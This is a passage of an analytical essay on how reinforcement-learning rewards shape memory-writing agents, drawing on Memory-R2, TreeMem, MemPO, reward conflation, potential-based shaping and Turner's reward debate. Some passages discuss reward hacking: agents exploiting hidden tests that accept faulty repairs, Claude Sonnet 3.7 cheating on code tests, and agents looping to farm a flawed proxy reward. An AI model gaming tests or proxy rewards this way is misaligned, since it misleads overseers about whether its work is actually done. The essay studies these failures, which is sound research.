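Qₜ stands for the questions that belong to session t, and R is the reward. The mean μ and standard deviation σ are taken over the 16 full rollouts in the global formula and over the four reruns in the local formula.

Suppose the four reruns of session 9 score 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. Their mean is 0.6 and their standard deviation is 0.14, so their advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. All four inherited the same errors from sessions 1 to 8, so those errors cannot explain the differences between them. The local score is based on testing the bank immediately, so it doesn't reflect whether later sessions overwrite a good entry. The global score does, but it is noisier.

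Neither formula fully accounts for deletions. Suppose that in session 9 the manager deletes a correct entry from session 5. The questions about this entry belong to session 5, so the global formula lowers the credit of the writes in session 5, even though nothing was wrong with them. The deletion itself loses credit only if it also harms the answer to a question that belongs to session 9. As written, the reward does little to teach the agent to preserve old records. Preservation relies instead on the manager's instructions, which forbid losing a fact unless a new one contradicts it.

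### What the repair achieved

Yan and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time. They measured the F1 score and what share of the evidence needed to answer the questions was missing from the memory bank.

| Version | F1 | Needed evidence missing |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 49.7 | 6.7% |
| Ordinary GRPO, without local reruns | 46.6 | 10.2% |
| Equal weight for every token | 43.5 | 8.3% |
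| No gradual increase in sessions | 24.1 | 46.5% |

The local reruns are the central idea, but removing them lowers F1 the least of the three changes. The three-point gain from the reruns is probably not chance, since the full method's score varied by only about 0.6 points across three runs, but the extra training samples they supply could explain part of it.

The researchers also report a larger gain over Memory-R1, 50.6 against 43.1, when the answer agent is a trained model with 7 billion parameters. This comparison is less controlled because they took the 43.1 from the Memory-R1 paper, which used one training conversation instead of two and a slightly different test set.

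Training only the two memory roles, the extractor and the manager, while keeping the answer agent the same raised F1 from 30.6 to 49.7, so a reward based on another agent's answers can greatly improve what an agent writes. Most of the improvement seems to come from the manager. Training it alone gave an F1 of 45.3, while training the extractor alone gave 28.3, slightly worse than no training.

The improvement also carried over to four other benchmarks, although the agent had trained on only two conversations. This is some evidence that training strengthens something broader than a response to particular facts. That could be a general liking for records, or the agent may have become better at following its detailed instructions about what to store, which are the same in every setting.

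### From 8 sessions to 32

The largest effect in the table comes from training on shorter histories first. The agent trains on at most 8 sessions of each conversation, then on 16 and finally on 32, and the best version from each stage becomes the starting point for the next. An untrained agent makes many mistakes, and in a long conversation an early mistake can spoil everything after it. With at most 8 sessions, an early mistake affects fewer later writes, so the agent can learn the basic operations before it has to coordinate them over longer periods.

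With the same amount of computing, an agent that started directly on 32 sessions reached an F1 of 47 on the validation conversation and then fell to 27. The share of needed evidence missing from its memory bank rose from under 10% to over 70%, while the bank grew and then shrank erratically. The agent had learned to keep useful records, but whatever had been strengthened was not robust enough to survive further training with poor credit assignment.

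Under the gradual schedule, the bank held 194 entries at the end of the first stage, 416 at the end of the second and 483 at the end of the third. The bank grew by a factor of about 2.5 while the maximum number of sessions quadrupled, so these figures don't show an increasing tendency to keep records.

### The weight of long outputs

The extractor and the manager produce outputs of different lengths. If every token counts equally in the weight update, a 400-token list of facts has ten times the influence of a 40-token edit. Yan and colleagues argue that this biases the shared model towards verbose outputs and towards whichever role writes more.

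Their correction treats each call to the model as one unit. GRPO normally tracks how much more or less probable each token has become since the rollout. Here, the method takes an average over the n tokens of the call:

```
ρ = exp[(1/n) · Σ log(new probability of token / old probability of token)]
```

If every token has become 2% more probable, ρ is 1.02 whether the call has 40 tokens or 400, so the update gives every call the same weight.

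Removing this correction lowered F1 by six points, but that experiment measured answer quality and missing evidence, not output length. The argument is also incomplete, because with equal weight per token, a long output in a failed rollout has ten times the influence too. Outputs should grow on balance only if longer ones tend to occur in better rollouts.

The correction may itself affect length. When a 400-token call has a negative advantage, each token receives about a tenth of the penalty it would in a 40-token call, so padding dilutes the penalty for a bad entry. The agents still wrote more concisely after training, but the reward's size penalty may have contributed to this.

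The choice of grader can also make an agent's outputs longer. In one Memory-R1 experiment, Yan and colleagues rewarded the answer agent according to another language model's verdict instead of an exact match, and its answers became longer. When asked whether John and James had studied together, the exact-match version answered "Yes", while the version graded by a language model explained that they belonged to the same online programming group. Similar effects could lengthen an agent's records regardless of how it values them.

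### Averaging over what follows a write

*Tree-based Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Memory System* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different source of error. Its system, TreeMem, has a builder that extracts facts from a conversation, a summarizer that condenses them and a responder that uses both to answer a question. If all three receive the same final reward, the builder gets no reward for extracting good facts whenever the responder makes a mistake.

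TreeMem therefore tries several continuations of each memory write. The builder produces several candidate memories, the summarizer writes J summaries of each, and the responder gives K answers for each summary. A summary's credit is the average reward of its K answers. A memory's credit is the average reward of all J × K answers that depend on it, together with a length penalty.

Suppose J and K are both 2. A memory's first summary leads to two correct answers, and its second leads to one correct and one wrong. The summaries receive credits of 1 and 0.5, and the memory receives 0.75 before the length penalty. In an ordinary rollout that ended in the wrong answer, the memory and the second summary would have received 0. For the weight update, the program picks one path from each candidate memory, but every write on that path keeps the credit calculated from the full tree.

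Memory-R2 reruns alternative writes from the same prior history so that they can be compared fairly. TreeMem averages over what might happen after a write, so one unlucky answer doesn't decide the write's credit. Inherited memories are less of a problem for TreeMem because all its candidate memories start from the same conversation, and each training example uses only the session relevant to the question.

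Mao and colleagues tested the system on PersonaMem, a set of multiple-choice questions about users' preferences and how they change. With Qwen models and histories of 128,000 tokens, accuracy was 46% without training, 64% with one shared final reward and 75% with the tree. Switching only the builder back to the shared reward lowered accuracy to 65%, and switching only the summarizer lowered it to 62%. Training each role with its own hand-designed reward, such as one for how much relevant evidence the builder captured, gave 65%. In this test, using the final reward more precisely helped more than grading the intermediate work directly.

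### Coarse and precise credit

Giving every memory write in a successful rollout the same boost may strengthen writing in general, whereas comparing a write with its alternatives should strengthen writing that helps. For example, if four reruns of a session differ only in one pointless entry, their answers should be equally good, so training should not reinforce that entry.

This is an inference from how the methods work, and none of these experiments isolates the effect. It also concerns the speed and randomness of learning more than the eventual result, since even coarse credit does not favour pointless notes on average. But a habit of writing them may survive if training ends too soon.

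The closest evidence comes from Mao and colleagues, who found that TreeMem's memories took up a smaller share of the original conversation's tokens than those of agents trained on one shared reward. But TreeMem also penalized long memories, so precise credit may not be the cause. In Memory-R2, local reruns reduced the amount of missing evidence, so the agent kept more of what it needed, but this result doesn't show whether it also kept less unnecessary information. MemAgent learned to be selective with the least precise credit of all, but its fixed memory size forced it to discard something.

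A direct test would train the same agent once with shared credit and once with precise credit. The researchers would make writing optional, set no penalty for extra records, and count the records that the agent never reads later. If the inference is right, the agent trained with shared credit should write more of these unread records, at least early in training.

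## Rewards and penalties that fall on the records themselves

Some training methods score the records themselves as well as the final result, as Zhang and colleagues did with their reward for notes in MEMENTO. The agent then has a reason to write notes that doesn't depend entirely on whether they later help. How much this matters depends on what the score measures and whether the agent can earn it repeatedly.

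### Scoring a memory by the answer it makes likely

*MemPO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent that answers questions by searching. At every step, the agent writes a summary of what it has found so far, reasons about it, and then either searches again or answers. The program keeps only the latest step, so the summary has to carry all the earlier findings. In one example, the agent has to find how many Olympic teams a diver joined, given only that the diver went to the same high school as the musician DJ Khaled. After three searches, its summary names Mark Ruiz and the 2000 and 2004 teams, and it answers "2".

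The training data include the correct answer, so the researchers can check how probable the model finds it after reading the summary. They reward each summary as follows:

```
R(summary) = P(correct answer | question, summary)
           − P(correct answer | question, all earlier steps)
```

P is a root of the product of the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer's tokens. Suppose P is 0.5 when the model reads all the earlier steps and 0.7 when it reads the summary. The summary has made the important facts easier to use, so its reward is +0.2. If the summary instead leaves out the diver's name and P drops to 0.1, its reward is −0.4.

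The method converts these scores into advantages by comparing them across all the summaries in a group of 16 rollouts. A summary's tokens receive this memory advantage plus the ordinary advantage of the whole rollout, while all other tokens receive only the rollout's advantage. A good summary can therefore be reinforced even when the rollout fails. For example, if a failed rollout has an advantage of −1 and one of its summaries has a memory advantage of +1.5, that summary's tokens receive a net advantage of +0.5, while tokens outside the summaries receive −1.

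Li and colleagues trained the same memory-writing agent with and without the memory reward, and it performed better with the reward. On tasks that combined ten questions, the average P over the first ten steps rose in the agent trained with the memory reward and fell in the other. This second result is weaker evidence, because the reward trained the agent to raise P.

The reward does not favour writing more records. The agent has to write one summary per step, and a sentence that doesn't make the answer more likely adds nothing to the score. The agent also has little reason to prolong a search to write more summaries, because the memory advantage applies only to the summary's tokens, not to the decision to keep searching.

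### Graders who like good notes

A record can also earn reward because a grader likes it. Developers often train a reward model, a network that scores an agent's behaviour, on people's choices between short clips of that behaviour. Suppose a reviewer compares two versions of step 20 in the running example, one in which the agent writes notes.md and one in which it doesn't. The reviewer sensibly picks the first because it is more likely to end in a working repair, but the reward model may learn to reward writing the file whether or not it helps the repair.

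Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, call this mistake a conflation of reward and value. In their model, people judge a clip by the rewards in it plus the value of its final state, which is the reward they expect to follow. A common training method assumes that people consider only the rewards in the clip. The researchers prove that if people compare single steps from the same starting point, and the method has unlimited data, the learned reward differs from the value only by a constant. In the running example, the values are 0.8 with the file and 0.5 without it, so the reward model would give 0.3 more for having the file. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

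This is a prediction about how graders would affect note-taking, but there is some evidence from other settings. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Ho and others, which found that people often give feedback on how good an action is rather than on its immediate reward. They also describe an agent that Ibarz and others trained in 2018 to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a learned reward. The agent had to use a ladder to reach a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely because the learned reward already gave it credit for being close.

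A grader is sometimes right to prefer well-documented work, though. If somebody will have to maintain the program later, the notes are part of the job.

### How a small mixture changes the best policy

Marklund and colleagues define conflation with this equation:

```
c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)·r + β·V
```

Here r is the true reward for being in a state, and r̂ is the proxy reward that the agent tries to maximise. V is the state's value, the reward above the long-run average that the best policy will collect from there. The positive constant c and the constant k allow for rescaling, which doesn't change which policy is best. β is the degree of conflation, which is greater than 0 and at most 1.

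Their main example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state. From there it can reach an instrumental state, and from the instrumental state it can either move on to a terminal state or stay where it is. The terminal state always leads back to the common one. With a true reward of 20 for the terminal state, a 1 in 100 chance per step of leaving the common state, and a proxy that is wrong only about the instrumental state, the figures are:

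| State | True reward | Proxy reward | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 1% chance per step of moving on |
| Instrumental | −1 | 1 | the agent stays or moves on |
| Terminal | 20 | 20 | return to the common state |

A full cycle takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state and one in each of the others. The average rewards per step are then:

| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
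|---|---|---|
| Keep completing the cycle | 19 ÷ 102 = 0.19 | 21 ÷ 102 = 0.21 |
| Stay in the instrumental state | −1 | 1 |

Staying earns almost five times as much proxy reward as completing the cycle, even though it is the agent's worst option under the true reward. The proxy is wrong by only two points in one state. That error corresponds to a β of about 0.10, and a β of about 0.06 is already enough to change the best policy.

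Theorem 1 generalises this within the three-state example. For any minimum degree of conflation β, however small, a policy that is best by the proxy has a true average of −1 once the terminal reward is large enough and the chance of leaving the common state is small enough. The proof uses a terminal reward above 9/β², which is 900 for β = 0.1, and a chance of leaving below β/3. These values are sufficient but not necessary, since a reward of 20 was enough above.

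To apply this to records, suppose a coding agent maintains a program for years. The common state is routine work, and a serious fault turns up about once in 100 steps. The instrumental state is a step spent organising the archive of notes the agent needs for the repair, which uses time worth 1. The finished repair is worth 20. A grader who likes a well-kept archive gives each organising step a score of 1. The agent now scores best by leaving the fault unrepaired and improving its archive forever. It can rewrite headings, check dates and rebuild the index without adding any records, because the proxy rewards work on the archive rather than its size.

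This outcome depends on repairs being rare. If the wait for a fault averaged fewer than 19 steps, completing repairs would score better even under the flawed proxy. The outcome also depends on the agent being able to collect the score repeatedly. If the grader gave only one point per repair for a tidy archive, the agent would gain nothing by continuing to tidy.

### Why the theorem doesn't cover the final reward

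The theorem assumes that the reward is already wrong and concerns the policy that maximises it. The running example has no such error when the final reward is the only one, because the existence of notes.md earns nothing at any step. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, gives chess as a similar case. A player protects the queen only because doing so helps them win, and a designer can express this exactly by rewarding wins, penalising losses and giving 0 to every other position.

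An agent can still learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. For example, an agent trained to open chests with keys may collect more keys than it can use. The error here is in what the agent learns, so a theorem about faulty rewards neither predicts it nor rules it out.

Training uses the change in the critic's estimate, so a critic that raises its estimate as soon as notes.md exists does not bring conflation back. The step that writes the file gets credit, and a later step in which the file still exists gets 0. An agent that lingered over its notes would get no further credit, and it would lose some once the critic lowered its estimate because time was running out.

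The theorem also concerns averages over unlimited time, while a training rollout ends. A time limit does not fully prevent the problem, however. An agent that could collect one point per step for its archive over the last 180 steps of a rollout would still earn 180 points, far more than the 20 for a repair. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to arise wherever highly rewarded states are hard to revisit and useful but unrewarding ones are easy to stay in. They leave proving a general theorem to future work and concede that their definition is probably too strict for real reward models.

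### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

Developers have a good reason to reward intermediate steps, because an agent that earns nothing until step 200 learns slowly. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to do this that keeps the best policy the same. The developer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays a bonus for each move from a state s to the next state s′:

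```
F = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)
```

Suppose the potential Φ is 0.3 whenever a useful notes.md exists and 0 otherwise, and the discount γ is 1. Writing the file earns +0.3, deleting it earns −0.3, and keeping, rereading or tidying it earns 0. If the developer also sets Φ to 0 at the end of the rollout, an agent that still has the file loses 0.3 then, so the bonuses add up to zero in every rollout. They give the agent credit as soon as it writes the file, but they don't change which complete rollout is best.

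The same method fixes the three-state example. With a potential of 1 in the instrumental state and 0 elsewhere, the agent gains 1 when it arrives there, loses 1 when it leaves, and gains nothing by staying. The averages are again 0.19 for completing the cycle and −1 for staying.

A bonus for making progress must come with a penalty for undoing it. Marklund and colleagues mention a 1998 experiment in which a simulated cyclist earned reward for moving closer to a goal and learned to circle it without ever arriving. An agent with a bonus for every new note and no penalty for deletions could similarly write and delete the same note over and over. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known failures of this kind to bonuses that were not differences in potential. They also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, only bonuses that are differences in potential are guaranteed to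 leave the best policy unchanged.

The guarantee applies to the best policy, which an agent may not have learned by the time training stops. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning methods, these bonuses lead to the same updates as starting the learner with higher estimates for the favoured states. A bonus for notes therefore acts like an initial guess that notes are useful. Experience then corrects the guess, but a mistaken one could persist if training were short.

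MemPO's reward also subtracts one estimate from another, but it compares a summary with the history behind it rather than one state with the next, so this guarantee doesn't apply.

### A price on size

Other rewards push against large records. In Memory-R2, Yan and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward for correct answers when the memory bank outgrows its budget:

```
penalty = 0                  if B ≤ α·C
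penalty = (B − α·C) / C      if B > α·C

reward  = F1 − λ·penalty
```

B is the number of tokens in the memory bank, C is the number of tokens in the conversation so far, α is the share that the bank may occupy without penalty, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose α is 0.1 and the conversation has reached 20,000 tokens, so the bank can hold 2,000 tokens without penalty. A bank of 3,000 tokens has a penalty of 0.05, and with λ = 0.3 this lowers the reward by 0.015, or 1.5 points on the 100-point F1 scale. The extra 1,000 tokens are worth keeping if they improve the answers by more than 1.5 points. Once the conversation reaches 30,000 tokens, the same bank has no penalty.

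Yan and colleagues tried penalty weights of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 with two model sizes, and 0.3 gave the best answers with both. They suggest that a weaker penalty leaves redundant or noisy entries in the memory bank, while a stronger one removes evidence the agent needs. If they are right about the weaker penalty, the reward for answers alone was not enough to clear out surplus records during their training, even though those records made the answers worse.

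Surplus entries can keep the agent from retrieving useful ones. One version of the answer agent receives at most 30 entries for each speaker, chosen by similarity to the question. If the bank contains 30 near-copies of one remark, they can crowd out the single entry that holds the answer.

### Deletion, reading costs and the value of another note

Memory-R2 has no separate reward for deleting. A deletion helps if it removes an entry that would have misled the answer agent or crowded out a more useful one, or if it shrinks a bank that is over budget. In the example above, deleting a 20-token entry reduces the penalty and so adds only 0.0003 to the reward, while deleting an entry that turns out to matter could make an answer wrong. The memory manager's instructions allow deletion only after a contradiction, so it can't delete an entry just because it is old or has become less relevant. When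 a new fact repeats a stored one, the manager should leave the bank unchanged. An agent trained this way has reason to avoid writing duplicates, but its instructions rarely allow it to delete existing entries.

Reading a record also takes tokens. If a MemPO agent adds 100 unnecessary tokens to its summary at step 2 and carries them through step 12, the model reads about 1,000 extra tokens. The developer pays for these, but the agent learns to avoid them only if a reward penalizes them or a fixed limit restricts them. MemPO's reward has no term for length. Its agents still used about 14% fewer tokens than MEM1 on average, but they had instructions to write concise summaries.

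Even without a penalty, each further note tends to be worth less than the one before. Suppose the first note in the running example raises success by 30 percentage points, a second one on how to run the tests adds five, and a third adds one. If each note also lowers success by two points because writing it uses up steps, the net gains are +28, +3 and −1, so the average final reward is highest with two notes. Without that loss, a third note would raise the reward too, but a note that adds nothing would not.

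When notes stop being useful depends on the task. Li and colleagues compared an agent that wrote summaries with one that kept its whole history in context. Summaries brought no benefit on single questions that required several searches, where the agent that wrote them had an F1 of 50.8 and the full-history agent 51.7. On ten questions at once, the agent with summaries scored 24.2 and the full-history agent 11.0. An agent that trains on longer and longer tasks therefore has a real reason to keep more records.

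Training favours records beyond their usefulness only if the reward depends on their number or volume, as with an unlimited bonus per note or a grader who is impressed by length. Zhang and colleagues' five-note limit rules out an unlimited bonus. Memory-R2's budget works against a grader's preference for length, but only when the records exceed the budget. Below that, a useless record earns the agent nothing and lowers the reward only if it makes the answers worse.

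## What the reward strengthens: a habit, a value estimate or a goal

When a reward strengthens a memory write, the network could be learning a habit that links a situation to an action, a high value estimate for states that contain records, or a goal that guides the agent's planning.

### What the network would have to store

A habit would be a link from situation to action, which requires the network to represent less than a value estimate or a goal does. The weights would store which features of the context, such as an unfamiliar program and a fresh discovery, make a memory write likely. Nothing in the network would have to represent what the file is for.

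If the reward strengthens a value estimate, the network would contain a number that estimates how well things are going and rises whenever the context shows a record. The number would affect actions only if another part of the network predicted what each available action leads to and favoured the one with the highest estimate.

A goal requires more of the network than a habit or a value estimate does. The network would have to represent both an outcome, such as "my findings are saved", and what brings it about, and then choose actions because they lead to that outcome.

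Suppose the agent from the running example gets a 60-step job with no reset, and the folder where it normally keeps notes is read-only.

| What training left behind | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| A link from situation to action | It tries to create notes.md, gets an error and returns to the repair |
| A high estimate for states with records | It takes another action that produces a record at once, such as saving the file in a different folder |
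| An aim of having records | It finds out who controls the folder, requests access, waits for it and then writes the file |

Flexible behavior, such as taking several steps that are useful only for getting the record, is evidence that the agent has a goal, but the goal need not be about records. An agent that only wants to finish the repair might take the same steps if it wrongly believes that a reset is coming.

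### Turner's claim about reward

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward is a signal that updates the network by strengthening certain actions in certain situations. Because the signal doesn't describe a goal for the network to adopt, Turner says we can't infer that an agent rewarded only for finishing tasks will want to finish tasks or want the reward.

Turner's example is an agent that learns to put away trash. A person presses a button each time a piece of trash goes into the can, and each press triggers an update. Just before the press, the network is processing the trash, the can and the movement of its gripper, so the update strengthens computations about those things. If the agent later discovers that the button causes the updates, Turner sees no reason why it would seize the button, because training has never strengthened any computation aimed at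 the button.

Likewise, in the running example, the final reward is 1 whether the agent was trying to fix the bug, please the user or leave good notes. So we can't conclude that the agent cares only about repairs just because the reward was for the repair, or that it cares about records just because the reward strengthened a memory write.

Turner also argues that training can select for agents with high reward without producing agents that seek reward. Suppose an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Training then selects just as strongly for reaching red objects as for earning reward.

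Records are a weaker case than the red object because they coincide less closely with reward. In the running example, 20% of the rollouts with notes fail and 50% of those without notes succeed. A policy whose only goal was to have notes.md would therefore earn less than one that also had the repair as a goal. The final reward favours having the repair as a goal, but it does not rule out having the notes as a goal too.

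### Replies to Turner

One commenter on the post argued that an agent with a sophisticated understanding of the world will do better by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. The two policies differ wherever the grader makes mistakes. For example, a reward-seeking agent can exploit hidden tests that accept a faulty repair, so training should strengthen reward-seeking over time. The commenter added that limited exploration would prevent this only if the reward matched task completion perfectly in practice, which is a very strong condition.

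Another commenter thought the outcome was harder to predict, because reward and task completion usually occur together in the first successful attempts, so the agent could come to want either or both. What it wants by the time it understands its own training may affect what it learns afterwards.

A third objection was that Turner's argument covers only a narrow class of agents, which excludes language models. Turner did limit the claim to policy-gradient methods such as PPO, but developers train language models with these methods. In 2022 Turner asked why an agent would think about reward at all early in training. In a 2025 note, Turner conceded that a language model can have such thoughts from the start because of pretraining, the earlier stage in which it learns to continue human text, and that training on human feedback may well reinforce them.

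In a review of the post, the researcher Olli Järviniemi agrees that trained agents are not reward-seekers by definition, but he thinks various forms of reward-seeking are very likely. He cites Claude Sonnet 3.7, which sometimes cheated on the tests for its code. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* (2023) restates Turner's claim in a similarly limited form, that a policy trained with current methods does not necessarily act to maximize its reward function. The argument about records depends only on this limited claim, which is easy to accept.

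If the first commenter is right about capable agents, the case for an intrinsic drive to keep records is weaker. An agent that chooses actions for their expected reward writes notes.md only when it expects the notes to raise that reward, so its record-keeping is still instrumental. An attachment to records is more plausible on Turner's view, which allows training to make an agent value something that merely accompanied reward, but his view doesn't make that attachment likely.

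Pretraining also affects what a reward strengthens. Turner suggests that updates follow concepts the network already has. An animal that already runs from wolves may, after a frightening encounter with a bear, learn to run from large furry animals in general. A language model has trained on a great deal of text about documentation before it creates notes.md, so a reward for that file might strengthen documenting in general. It has also trained on text about preparing for interruptions, and the reward might strengthen that instead.

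### Which goal gets the credit

Suppose the agent wrote notes.md because it wanted to finish the repair and expected a reset. Training could credit the high-level goal of finishing the repair, or only the thoughts closest to the action, such as "this is worth writing down". In the second case, training could build a tendency to write that no longer depends on that goal.

Turner described a person licking a lollipop as thinking about the lollipop and about picking it up, and said that reward reinforces these thoughts. Another researcher replied that this seemed to assume very poor credit assignment, which could not identify the high-level goal behind an action. The researcher found this plausible for humans but doubted it would hold for advanced AI systems. Turner denied making the assumption and asked how better credit assignment would work.

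A reader then gave the example of a person with two strategies for feeling good, taking drugs alone and spending time with friends, each of which chooses the day's actions. Suppose, with numbers invented here, that drugs give 10 units of pleasure a day but the brain credits that strategy on only one day in ten, while friends give 4 units and the brain credits them every day. Over 30 days, drugs receive 30 units of credit and friends receive 120, so the brain strengthens spending time with friends more. A learner that credited both strategies every day would strengthen drug-taking more instead, because it gives more pleasure.

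Neural networks have no comparable loss built in. The standard policy gradient calculation traces each token's probability back through all the computations that affected it. If the aim of finishing the repair helped produce the memory write, some of the credit reaches that aim. This supports the researcher who doubted that AI systems would credit only the nearest thoughts. But credit also reaches any other computation that made the write more likely.

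A small calculation shows what can happen. Suppose two signals in the network affect its preference for writing. One is active when the task will need the information after a reset. The other is active whenever the agent has found something it could record. Half the jobs are long, so both signals are active, and reliable notes bring a net gain of 0.28. The other half are short, so only the "could record" signal is active, and writing costs 0.02. With a writing probability of 0.4 on both kinds of job, the average push on each signal's weight is:

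```
needed later:  0.5 × 0.24 × 0.28                      = 0.0336
could record:  0.5 × 0.24 × 0.28 − 0.5 × 0.24 × 0.02  = 0.0312
```

The factor 0.24 is p(1 − p), as in the earlier calculation. At first, the general tendency to record grows 93% as fast as the tendency that depends on need. Later, when the agent writes on nearly every long job, those jobs barely change either weight, and the small loss of reward from writing on short jobs begins to reduce the general tendency. If training has no short jobs, or writing on them doesn't lower the reward, the two weights grow equally and nothing reduces the general one.

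This general tendency could be just a habit. The calculation shows how writing can become partly independent of the task, but not how the agent would come to pursue records for their own sake.

Language models add another complication because they often write out their reasons before they act. At step 20, the agent might write "I will need this after the reset" or "Findings should always be documented", and then create the same file. GRPO gives the tokens of the reason the same advantage as the tokens of the memory write. Suppose the agent gives the task-related reason and writes with probability 0.3, gives the general reason and writes with probability 0.1, and otherwise does not write. Notes succeed 80% of the time whatever the stated reason, and the average success rate is 62%. If the network holds a separate preference for each of the three options, the pushes are:

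```
task-related reason, then write:   0.3 × (0.80 − 0.62) = +0.054
general reason, then write:        0.1 × (0.80 − 0.62) = +0.018
no write:                          0.6 × (0.50 − 0.62) = −0.072
```

The reward strengthens both reasons, but it strengthens the one the agent already gives more often three times as much. It therefore amplifies any lead a reason has from pretraining or the developer's instructions. For example, Anthropic's instruction to assume interruption should favour the task-related reason. However, the written reason may not be what caused the memory write, so strengthening the sentence does not necessarily strengthen the aim it expresses.

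### What a critic prefers and what the policy does

A critic only helps to calculate credit during training, though its estimate looks like a desire for records. In the running example, the estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.8 as soon as notes.md exists. The policy normally runs without the critic after release, and GRPO never uses one.

Training could still have transferred the critic's preference to the policy. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether this happens in the video game CoinRun. An agent starts at the left of each level and must pass enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. In training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall, and touching it ended the episode. The researchers trained the agents with PPO, which uses a critic.

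They first measured the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. The coin made no discernible difference, but the estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, because the critic had learned to associate reward with the end wall.

The researchers then let the agent pass through the wall. It kept moving right and went through all 114 times it reached the wall. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall and fell as the agent went past. If the policy had taken on the critic's preference, the agent would have stopped at the wall or gone back to it. The policy had instead learned to move right, which was neither what the critic rated highest nor what the reward was for.

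This may have happened because each training episode ended at the coin. The policy never had to choose between staying at the wall and going past it, so the critic's lower estimates for the far side could not affect the policy. "Move right" and "go to the wall" required the same actions in every training level.

An agent trained with a critic that gives high estimates to states with notes could differ from its critic in the same way. For example, the policy might create notes.md when it enters an unfamiliar folder but do nothing to protect the file, even though the critic's estimate would drop if the file disappeared. The policy could also protect files that don't affect the critic's estimate.

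The CoinRun result shows that a critic's value estimates and a policy's behavior can diverge, but the agents were small networks that chose moves from images, so it doesn't establish how often this happens in language models. A large policy network might also develop estimates of its own chances of success without a separate critic. A developer could keep the critic after training and use it to choose among several proposed actions, in which case the higher value it assigned to notes would directly affect what the agent did.

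### An agent with its own source of reward

Some artificial agents do acquire an internal reward. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) built one in *Value Internalization* to model how a child might keep a parent's values when the parent is away. Their agent moves around a five-by-five grid with three obstacles. A caregiver gives it 0.4 points for reaching a green square, and it loses 0.045 points for each step forward. After 6,000 episodes the caregiver leaves, but training continues.

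Once the caregiver's reward was gone, an ordinary agent received only penalties for moving forward, so further training soon taught it to stop going to the green square.

The researchers gave another agent an extra network, the internal social reward model. While the caregiver was present, this network learned to predict the caregiver's reward from the current state and action. After the caregiver left, its predictions replaced the missing reward:

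```
U = Rₑ + P·Rₛ + (1 − P)·Rᵢ
```

U is the total reward that trains the policy, Rₑ is the penalty for moving, Rₛ is the caregiver's reward, and Rᵢ is the internal reward. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise. With this addition, the agent kept reaching the green square as often as an agent whose caregiver had stayed.

The internal reward also helped the agent learn to handle more obstacles. After training with one obstacle, it practised with five, using only its internal reward. It did significantly better than a copy whose weights stayed fixed, and not measurably worse than an agent that still received the caregiver's true reward. But when the researchers trained the internal reward model on a twelfth of the data, the agent earned more internal reward while reaching the green square less often, because it had learned to move in loops that the faulty model rewarded.

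In another version, the agent had to move a boulder so that a second agent could reach a goal. The caregiver gave a reward only when the second agent arrived, and the first agent kept helping after the caregiver left. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that a real caregiver might praise the first agent as soon as it moved the boulder. Without a way to work out what the praise was for, the agent would learn that moving boulders was the goal.

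In the same way, a grader rewarding notes.md could train an internal model to keep rewarding the file after the grader is removed. If the only reward came when the repair passed its tests, the internal model would reward the file only if it made an error.

Ordinary language-model training lacks the learned reward that makes this possible, one that stays with the agent and keeps updating its weights after the outside reward ends. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner note a resemblance to training on human feedback, which also uses a learned reward model. But the developer runs that model during training, and it normally doesn't update the agent after release.

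This also means that a released agent can keep taking notes without having internalized anything. The ordinary grid agent lost its behavior because training continued without the caregiver's reward, but a released model normally isn't trained further.

### Value in how the options are divided

Aronowitz (2024) argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that an agent's values can lie in how it divides the possibilities into options, as well as in its rewards and value estimates. The agent has to make this division before it can compare its options. Her example is Masha, who grew up keeping Jewish dietary law and later became an atheist. Masha no longer thinks it matters whether she mixes meat and dairy, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself "meat or dairy?" If she asked "spicy or not?", she might end up with a different meal. Aronowitz concludes that Masha is ambivalent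 and still partly holds her old values.

An agent could treat records in this way. When it finds the cause of a bug, it might consider which file to record the finding in, but never whether to record it. It would write more notes than an agent that considered whether the finding was worth recording, even if both gave the same estimates to any options they compared, because its preference for records would lie in which options it considered.

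A simpler explanation is that the division only reflects what the agent values elsewhere. Aronowitz accepts this for some artificial agents. If a designer builds an agent to escape hedge mazes and gives it the map that best serves that purpose, the map follows from the reward and adds no value of its own. She rejects the explanation for humans because their divisions also come from language, culture and personal history. In one experiment she cites, French speakers were more likely than German speakers to mark a new event in a video when the direction of motion changed, in line with how their languages describe movement.

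Language models seem to fall between these cases. Reward shapes how they divide their options, but so do human text and the developer's instructions. An agent instructed to record all progress could learn to sort every finding by where to save it, even if doing so never increased its final reward. That division would then have an intelligible source outside the reward, as Aronowitz requires. Nobody has shown that this happens, and her argument is about humans and agents with similar limits.

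Even if it did happen, the agent would not necessarily value records intrinsically in the sense used here. It might stop asking where to save a finding as soon as it noticed that nobody would read the file. Aronowitz does describe how such a division could lead to something stronger. In her example, Zaid doesn't care about birds, but he spends so much time with his bird-loving brother that he starts to divide up the world as his brother does. In her view, this gives him some reason to start caring about birds, because caring about them would make his values more coherent. She isn't sure that readers will find this intuitive. It is also harder to apply to a language model, because rewarding the model for finished tasks gives it no direct incentive to bring its values into line with the questions it asks.

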